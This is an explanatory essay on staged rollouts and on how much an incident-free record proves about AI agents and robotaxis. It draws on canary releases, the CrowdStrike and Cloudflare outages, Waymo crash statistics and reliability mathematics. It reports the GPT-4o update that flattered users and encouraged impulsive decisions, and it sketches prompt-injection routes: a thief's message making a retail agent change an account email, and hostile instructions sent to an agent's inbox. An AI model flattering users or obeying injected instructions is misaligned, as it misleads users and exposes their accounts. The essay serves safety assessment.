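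Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says a company should test an agent across its whole workflow before deployment. The retailer would have to test everything from the customer's message to the altered account, not only the edit command. The company should then introduce the agent gradually, starting with certain users or features, much as in a canary release.

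The framework is guidance. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, said that the IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the IMDA updated the framework on May 20.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a stricter system, in which an outside body would issue each agent an "autonomy certificate". They define five levels of autonomy by what the user does: operate the agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its actions or only observe. The certificate would set the highest level at which the agent may work, given its particular model, instructions, tools and surroundings. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and a structured argument, like a safety case, that it stays within that level. The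 outside body would then run its own tests.

To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then let the user advise it, and so on until it reached that rate. The level would depend on how much help the agent needed.

This proposal covers changes to an agent's settings. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and one of the paper's examples is a tool that can alter a database. The developer would then have to apply again, with a faster procedure for minor updates. But the certificate would limit how independently an agent works, which doesn't ensure that it works safely. An agent that always asks before editing an account could keep its certificate even if it proposes bad edits.

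OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers new models at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model isolated from the internet. When staff use the model, it can gain access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays logs from its coding agent, Codex. Before public release, it runs more tests and publishes a summary of the results. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers.

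The main change between research and staff use is what the model can access. OpenAI therefore treats wider access as a reason to gather new evidence, even when the model is the same. Its customers can give their own agents in ChatGPT wider access without any such review.

### Learning by supervised use

A team that runs office agents could reply that this is far too much testing for most changes. Someone can move a misfiled message back, but nobody can undo a crash, so the comparison with robotaxis is weak here. A week of supervised filing costs less than building a simulator, and it may be better evidence because the messages and tools are real. OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test and the live product, and a supervised trial largely avoids those differences.

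This is a good argument when mistakes are easy to notice and undo, as with labels, internal notes and drafts. For such tasks, it could be reasonable to begin serious testing with a supervised trial instead of leaving the trial until last.

If the agent changes the email address on an account, the retailer can restore the old one in seconds, but a thief may use the account before anyone notices the change. A short trial may also attract few attackers, because few people know that the agent can edit accounts. The retailer should therefore test the agent on a copy of the database, including with simulated attacks, before starting a supervised trial.

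The trial would also test the agent and its reviewer together. Suppose the reviewer corrects 3% of 500 edits a day. Customers see almost no mistakes, but if the retailer turned off approvals, about 15 wrong edits a day would go through, plus any the reviewer was already missing. Removing the reviewer would further widen the agent's scope, and the log of corrections is better evidence for that decision than the number of edits the reviewer approved.

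## Widening in stages: canary releases, feature flags and limited launches

The online retailer could phase out its review of the agent's edits. It could first let the agent edit accounts without approval for one customer in twenty, keep the reviewer for everyone else, and compare the two groups before going further. Software engineers call this a canary release. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running reliable services, defines the practice as releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result.

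A canary release provides some evidence about whether a change is good, but it is much better at limiting the damage a bad change can do.

### How a canary release works

For the retailer's agent, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose a small group that resembles the rest. The retailer could pick customers at random. It should assign whole customers and not single requests, because one edit can affect what the same customer asks for next.
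2. Run a comparison group at the same time. Here it consists of the customers whose edits still go to a reviewer.
3. Write down the measures and stop rules before starting. The retailer might end the trial after a single account takeover, or if wrong edits reach twice the comparison group's rate.
4. Widen in steps, perhaps to 20% of customers, then half, then all of them, with a pause at each step to read the results.
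5. Keep a way back, and try it out before anyone needs it.

A team without a comparison group can only compare the service before and after the change, which Google considers risky. If the change goes out on a Monday, the team may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The team also has to track the two groups' figures separately. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise. The fault is obvious only when engineers look at the canary group by itself.

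Google recommends checking for obvious failures, such as crashes, in a small first stage and leaving subtler measures for larger stages. It suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, partly because more measures produce more false alarms, and engineers who see too many start to ignore them. If each of twelve independent measures has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%.

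The trial must also last at least as long as it takes to see the result of one task. An address change takes a second, but the retailer may not learn that the address was wrong until a parcel goes missing.

Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is a worthwhile reduction for a precaution that takes fairly little effort, but other safeguards are needed for the remaining three-quarters.

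### Switching on a function without a release

Engineers often run a canary release with a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users. Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of Google's guide, that flags let engineers release software without yet enabling the new functions in it. A company can ship five new functions switched off, then turn them on one at a time. If one causes problems, engineers can turn it off and leave the others running.

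In ordinary software, someone has to write a new function before a flag can turn it on, and the code normally goes through tests before release. But an agent's model can often use a new permission as soon as it gets one. If the retailer's agent is already connected to the account database, a single switch could let it edit accounts as well as read them. This change would involve no new model or software version, so a company that tests only its releases wouldn't test it.

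The same kind of switch makes it easy to launch in stages. The retailer could enable editing for 5% of customers, or keep two copies of the agent and give only one the new permission. But a team that regards the switch as a preference will probably turn it on for everybody.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose 0.5% of edits are wrong when a person reviews them and 1% are wrong when nobody does. The retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. A standard approximation gives the number of tasks it needs in each group:

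n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 4,700. The table assumes the agent makes 500 edits a day, split evenly between the groups.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Tasks needed in each group | Time at 250 edits a day per group |
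|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | About 430 | 2 days |
| 0.5% and 1% | About 4,700 | 19 days |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | About 47,000 | 6 months |

An even split exposes half the customers, which defeats much of the purpose of a canary release. With one customer in twenty, the canary group would produce only 25 edits a day and take about six months to reach 4,700. The retailer could manage with fewer canary edits because the comparison group would be much larger, but the trial would still take months. Someone also has to check the edits to find the wrong ones, which would take 39 hours for 4,700 edits at 30 seconds each.

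The stop rules must also account for repeated looks at the data. A team that checks every morning and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

Severe failures are harder still to find. Suppose the agent hands an account to a thief once in 50,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in 5,000 tasks is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^5,000 ≈ 9.5%

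So about nine trials in ten would end without a takeover. A company that then widened the agent's work to a million tasks a month should expect about twenty takeovers a month.

Large faults are easier to detect. If a change made one edit in five wrong, the retailer would expect ten mistakes in the first 50 edits, enough to see that something had broken without a statistical test. Even the small group would reach 50 edits in two days.

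### Configuration that reached everyone at once

In Google's experience, releases of software or configuration trigger most incidents. Yet two large companies released their software in stages but their configuration all at once.

CrowdStrike sells security software, called the sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also often sent out configuration files describing new attack techniques for the sensor to look for, and these files were not released in stages.

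On July 19, 2024, one such file crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then, according to The Stack, it had brought down more than 8.5 million systems.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new detection feature, which expected 21 inputs, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the test files and the first files that customers received accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The July file required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

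CrowdStrike had released the July file partly because of a stress test in March and four earlier files that had worked. Those files had worked only because they never used the broken part. Similarly, the retailer agent's successful lookups don't test its edit command, because they never use it.

A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, since the computers crashed soon after loading the file. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and paused, it might have crashed only about 85,000. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the ones that had already crashed. The company said about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online on July 29, ten days after the release. It has since added canary testing for these files, after which it sends them to gradually larger groups and waits after each one.

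Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made a similar mistake on November 18, 2025. Its bot detection system relied on a configuration file that the company regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, and the software that read it failed because the file exceeded a limit. Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30.

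The database change was gradual, which made the problem harder to understand. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so a good file might follow a bad one five minutes later. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Although the database change was staged, each bad file still went to the whole network. An agent in a small trial could cause the same trouble if it wrote to a customer database that every other agent and employee used.

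Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, and this time an off switch caused it. Engineers were gradually releasing a security improvement when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Nobody had used that switch on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed an old bug. About 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served failed for 25 minutes.

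Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had put software releases through a series of gates, but not configuration changes. Each software team had to define in advance what counted as failure, how the release would widen and what to do if it went wrong. A release started with employees' traffic, then went to customers with free accounts, and reversed automatically if a step failed. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended this method to configuration changes on the products that handle customers' traffic.

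Both companies moved fast because their configuration files defended customers against attackers, and a defense that takes a week to arrive may be useless. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". The argument for speed is even weaker for most new agent permissions, which save labor and can usually wait, but it's much stronger for removing a permission during an attack. An agent's operator therefore has good reason to add permissions slowly and be able to remove them quickly, though after Cloudflare's December outage it would be unwise to rely on an untested off switch.

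### The update that users liked

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025, it ran standard evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the evaluations looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update.

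OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to fully restore the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped, because more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These measures can favor flattery, because people often enjoy it. The update had also added thumbs ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win.

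The individual parts of the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. A team that tests new permissions separately could likewise miss the risks they create in combination.

A slower rollout would still have helped. OpenAI recognized the problem about two days after everyone had the update, so holding the new version at 5% of users over that weekend would have exposed far fewer people to the flattering answers. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

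### Selected riders and higher-priced plans

In November 2025 Waymo limited its freeway rides to people who had signed up for them. According to eWeek, the cars used a freeway only when it made the trip "meaningfully faster". KGO-TV's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025) reports that Waymo planned to offer the rides to more people and later expand them to more cities.

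Limiting who can ride reduces the number of freeway trips, and so the number of crashes if the software has a serious flaw, but it doesn't make any single trip safer. Because passengers don't drive, whether the first riders are typical matters much less than which freeways they use, at what hours and in what weather. The trial also exposes people in nearby vehicles, who haven't agreed to take part.

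A clean comparison group is also hard to find. The retailer can assign similar customers to two groups, but Waymo can't send half its freeway trips out with human drivers. It could compare whole journeys by freeway with whole journeys by city street between the same two places. Otherwise it has to rely on human crash rates for similar roads, and a fair benchmark is hard to choose.

OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, in stages by price. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Two months later, they were available to anyone with a $20 subscription.

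| Date in 2026 | Who could use Dots | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Subscribers to the Pro plan, from $100 a month | First release |
| November | Selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan as well | OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models |
| December 2 | All Plus subscribers, with Europe added | Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager |

Dent's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported the middle stage on November 20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are now on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan.

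*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the computing power Dots need and the chance to learn how people use them as reasons for starting small. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had worked with Pro users to make Dots more reliable, and that more efficient models had made the wider launch affordable. These reasons are sensible, but a lower cost per task doesn't show that the agent is safe for more people, and neither article mentions a target for mistakes or misuse that Dots had to meet before the wider launch.

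The first group also differed from the second. OpenAI described its Pro subscribers as power users and eager early adopters. They may be better than most at noticing when an agent goes wrong. They also pay at least $100 a month and probably give their agents more to do, whereas Cloudflare starts with its free customers because a failure there does the least harm. Starting with them may expose problems sooner, but it makes the early failure rate a poor forecast for other users.

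OpenAI also changed the agent while releasing it to more users. By December some tasks ran on different models than in September, and Ortiz reports that Dots had just gained the ability to sign in to websites. If mistakes become more common, OpenAI will find it harder to tell whether the new users, the new models or the sign-in function caused them. It could have avoided part of this problem by giving the sign-in function to Pro users first and adding it to the Plus plan a few weeks later.

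Some limits still apply to individual actions. Subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through the Wallet feature, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A new activity view lets users watch, stop or redirect what a Dot is doing. These controls can prevent a bad purchase however many people have the product, whereas a staged launch only reduces how many people are exposed to one.

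### What the first group can't reveal

Attackers have a reason to wait until the full release. Suppose a thief finds a message that persuades the retailer's agent to change an account's email address. Using it during the trial would alert the retailer when it works on only one customer in twenty, while after the full release it works on everyone. A trial with no attacks is therefore very weak evidence about security and can't replace simulated attacks.

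Dots will soon face a version of this problem. OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address, so that users can forward messages to it. If strangers can write to that address too, they will have a new way to send a Dot hostile instructions, and the two months of use before December will not show how it handles instructions sent that way.

Some harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. For example, a person may come to depend on a flattering chatbot over several months. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The retailer could catch wrong addresses by holding each stage open until the first month's orders had arrived, but nobody can hold a stage open long enough to see every slow effect.

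Other hazards rarely or never come up in the first group. A freeway launch in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area barely tests the cars in snow, and a few weeks of trips may include few of the construction zones that later gave robotaxis trouble. The employees who first try an office agent are unlikely to write to it in broken English or threaten to sue. Choosing the group at random helps it reflect the differences between customers, but doesn't help with conditions that are rare for all of them, such as those in the week before Christmas.

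An operator can widen faster when failures are obvious, immediate and easy to undo, as with mislabeled messages or slow web pages. It mostly needs a small starting group and a quick way to reverse the change, and it can learn the rest as it goes. If a failure is rare, hidden or permanent, starting with a small group mainly delays it until the wider release. Turning off the retailer's edit permission would stop the next wrong edit, but it wouldn't recover a parcel already sent to a thief. For such failures, the retailer would do better to add limits that still apply after the full release, such as a day's delay between a change of email address and a password reset.

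## Judging what a record without incidents proves

Suppose the retailer's agent edits 10,000 accounts during the staged launch without a known mistake. That record is evidence that the agent is safe and can do more, but it is weaker evidence than most people would guess. A short calculation gives the limit on how strongly the record supports that conclusion.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a task fails, and assume that the tasks are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

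(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n clean tasks would have less than a 5% chance, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, the retailer would expect three failures in n tasks, so a clean record is strong evidence only against rates that would produce at least three failures on average.

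After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,300. At 500 edits a day, that could still mean about one failure a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the retailer can't establish that from the record alone. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 2,100.

The same rule applies to the 25,000 test miles that California requires before an amendment. If the cars finish them without a crash, the upper bound is 120 crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in its service areas at 3.77 per million miles. A car with five times that rate would still have about a 62% chance of finishing the test without an injury crash.

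Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths for the RAND Corporation in 2016. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the desired confidence, the number of death-free miles a company needs is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

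Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to compare injury rates. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving them before release.

Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo (2026) reports that by June 2026 its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which they would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Waymo reached that mileage by carrying the public, so the evidence that RAND wanted before release is still available only afterwards.

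### Adding other evidence to the record

Computer scientists had met the same problem in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how reliable a system engineers could show it to be by running it. Suppose they know nothing in advance, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then:

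t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is 50%. Critical aircraft systems had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For even odds that a system would run a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to test it for that long without seeing one, which would take about 114,000 years.

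Finding and fixing faults during testing makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Tests tend to reveal the frequent faults early, while the rare ones stay in the system. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to be confident in the repaired version.

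A company usually knows something about its system before testing, such as how it was designed and which parts engineers have checked. Bayesian statistics combines a starting belief based on this knowledge with the test results. But if the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting belief, and an assessor can easily choose one that is too favorable.

Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce that danger. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its engineering target. They then calculate the result using the least favorable starting belief compatible with that statement.

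Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. Their engineering target, ε, was a death rate one hundredth of the human one. The assessor has a starting confidence θ that the car meets it. In the worst case, a car that misses the target is only just worse than the acceptable rate p, which makes it hard to tell apart from a good one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is acceptable is:

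θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

| Starting point | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver |
|---|---|
| RAND's method, with no starting belief | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car meets the target | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car meets the target | 476 million |

Good engineering evidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of the miles. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong claim, and a company's enthusiasm for its own product doesn't justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely. Engineers could verify that system by conventional methods, which they can't yet do for machine learning. An agent's equivalent might be a payment limit that the bank enforces, which holds whatever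 the model does.

Under this method, one death can add years to the time a company needs to gather enough evidence. To support a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a company with the same 90% starting confidence would need about 190 million miles with no deaths, but 3.9 billion miles with one. This is because the least favorable belief is that cars meeting the target almost never kill anyone, so a single death strongly suggests that this car doesn't meet it. A regulator could reasonably find this requirement too strict.

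### When the system or its surroundings change

Each of these calculations applies to one system in one environment, and widening an operating envelope changes the environment by definition. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much a record proves after such a change. In their example, a company has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers there. It wants to make the same claim about City B, and has some confidence that its cars will be at least as safe there as in City A.

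| Confidence that the cars are no more dangerous in City B | Further death-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the company is 99% confident that City B is no worse than City A, it needs 19 million miles. If it is only 80% confident, it needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A. This counterintuitive result arises because the company started in City A with 90% confidence in its engineering target, but for City B it has only the weaker belief that the second city is no worse than the first. The same figures apply if the company stays in City A and installs new software. In both cases, the old record is worth little unless the company has strong separate grounds to think the change does no harm.

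*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar answer with smaller numbers. It considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Dangerous situations make up 14% of what the car meets in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. In this example, 1,000 incident-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 incident-free summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

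That car is moving to easier conditions. Most expansions are to harder ones, such as from city streets to freeways or from reading accounts to editing them. The assessor then can't justify 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse, and without that confidence the old record counts for little or nothing under the method.

Companies also replace a system with one they believe is better, as when an agent's owner upgrades its model. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case estimate is that the new system fails in 11% of uses, because the assessor's remaining doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. After ten tests without a failure, the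 estimate drops to 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

More clean tests can't bring the estimate below 0.1%, because the assessor has no evidence that the old system was better than that. But a short retest is worth doing after a model upgrade, since even ten clean tasks are enough to show that a complete breakdown is unlikely.

### A dangerous road type inside a good average

A record can also look good because most of it concerns something else. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week on city streets and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company then opens a new road type, which makes up 2% of its miles and has ten times the old crash rate. The pooled rate becomes:

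0.98 × 0.67 + 0.02 × 6.7 ≈ 0.79

This is a rise of only 18%. The table shows the injury crashes that the company should expect in ten weeks.

| Miles counted | If the new roads were as safe as the old | With ten times the crash rate on the new roads |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 million | 27 | 32 |
| The 800,000 on the new road type | 0.5 | 5 |

An analyst who looks only at the total will probably miss the change, because chance alone would produce 32 or more crashes nearly one time in five. The company would need about 380 million miles, or nearly two years of driving, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the pooled rate. Counting crashes on the new roads separately would show about five instead of none or one, giving the analyst good reason to stop within ten weeks.

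The safety advantage the company advertises would barely change either. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet's advantage would fall from 82% to 79%. Both figures would be accurate, even though the cars would be more dangerous on the new roads than human drivers are on city streets.

An AI system can also get worse in one category without its average score falling. *TAME* (2026) tested rules for deciding which edits an AI system may make to itself. Under the strictest statistical rule, none of 608,743 accepted edits lowered the system's true average score. But without a separate rule to protect individual categories, the score in one category fell by up to 0.60.

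The retailer can make the same mistake with a clean record. If only 200 of its agent's 10,000 tasks used the new edit permission, only those 200 are evidence about that permission. The upper bound on its failure rate is then one in 67 tasks, rather than the one in 3,300 that all 10,000 tasks would give.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the longest record of any American robotaxi company, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes in five areas with those of human drivers there.

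| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

If human drivers had covered the same miles, Waymo estimates, they would have been in 841 more crashes that injured someone.

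Waymo counts every such crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and takes the data from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and local traffic volumes. Waymo adjusts those rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

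Some critics have suggested that robotaxis have fewer injuries partly because they often drive empty. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its advantage is just as large in crashes that deploy airbags as in crashes that cause injuries. That is a good answer, though it doesn't rule out a small effect from empty driving.

The results are also consistent across cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human rate in all five areas, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in June, said this consistency strengthens the conclusions. The Austin figure is somewhat reassuring because the insurers' institute had found that Waymo's crash rate there was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample that ended in 2024. Waymo has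 now driven 21 million miles in the city.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute also found a smaller overall reduction than Waymo did, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other.

Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust the human rates for time of day, because the traffic data is an annual average, and that it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths alone. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the 95% standard.

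Waymo also combines all its software releases, so its 82% advantage in injury crashes is an average across many versions. Recent versions weigh heavily in that average because the fleet has grown so quickly, with nearly a fifth of all the miles dating from April to June 2026. The advantage was also 82% at the end of March, and it would probably have shrunk by the end of June if the newest software had been much worse.

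The 82% figure is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets they serve, but it isn't evidence about freeways. The human rates exclude freeway crashes, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, though it doesn't report how many it has. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raised a related limit, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

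The breakdown by crash type is another reason not to apply the result to freeways. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 16 injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 158. These categories account for about 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, but freeways have few pedestrians or cyclists and no ordinary intersections. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways.

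Waymo also argues that good results after a launch build confidence in the process it uses to approve launches, and therefore in the next expansion. Favarò and colleagues more cautiously describe such results as confirming the company's earlier judgment for a specific domain.

Littlewood and Strigini analyzed this kind of argument too. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is:

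(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next area at six-sevenths, or about 86%, after five successes in five areas. Even a longer record doesn't rule out failure, since NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost Challenger. For another similar city, 86% is probably too low, because Waymo's engineers know much more about their process than the formula takes into account. But the formula applies only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and driving on freeways for the first time is a different kind of change from adding a similar city.

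### Why an agent's clean record is weaker

A car's sensors record almost every collision, and the law requires the company to report crashes. The retailer has neither advantage. If its agent puts a wrong email address on an account, the customer may not notice for months, and may then blame a typing error or shop somewhere else without complaining. An employee who spots the mistake may correct it without reporting it.

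If the retailer notices only a share d of the failures, it observes them at the rate d × p, so the rule of three's upper bound on the true rate p becomes 3/(n × d).

| Share of failures that the retailer notices | Upper bound after 10,000 tasks with no known failure |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10% | 1 in 330 |
| 1% | 1 in 33 |

The retailer doesn't know d, but it can estimate d by planting some wrong edits and counting how many are discovered. It can also pick 300 edits at random and check each one thoroughly, perhaps by asking the customer. If all 300 are right, the bound is 1 in 100. This is better evidence than 10,000 tasks without a complaint if customers report fewer than 3% of mistakes.

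Poor records can mislead an assessor even when the company notices the failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record how often a car's safety monitor was wrong, but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An agent's log that marks tasks only as "completed" or "failed" has the same gap, because refusing a genuine customer and giving an account to a thief would both be marked "failed".

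Interventions also remove evidence. When a specialist takes the wheel of a test car, nobody sees what the car would have done. Similarly, if a reviewer blocks an agent's edit, the retailer has to work out whether the edit would have done harm.

The rule of three also requires independent tasks, and an agent's tasks often aren't. It may handle every request of one kind correctly and every request of another kind wrongly. In the extreme case, 10,000 tasks that consist of 100 kinds of request, each repeated 100 times, amount to only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks, so it estimates uncertainty by resampling whole source tasks instead of treating every case as independent.

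A record without incidents can still be useful when its tasks aren't independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derived conservative bounds for failure-free testing that include the assessor's doubts about independence. A company with such doubts can therefore make a weaker claim from its record. It still has to judge how similar its tasks are, which is hard if it stores only a count of them.

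An agent's model may also change while the record is growing. If the 10,000 tasks ran on four models in turn, 2,500 on each, the bound based on the current model's tasks alone is about 1 in 830. The earlier tasks add some evidence if the retailer has good reason to believe that each new model is at least as reliable as the last on this work. Waymo's record has the same weakness in principle, but Waymo tests each release against its acceptance criteria, while the retailer may not know that its supplier has changed the model.

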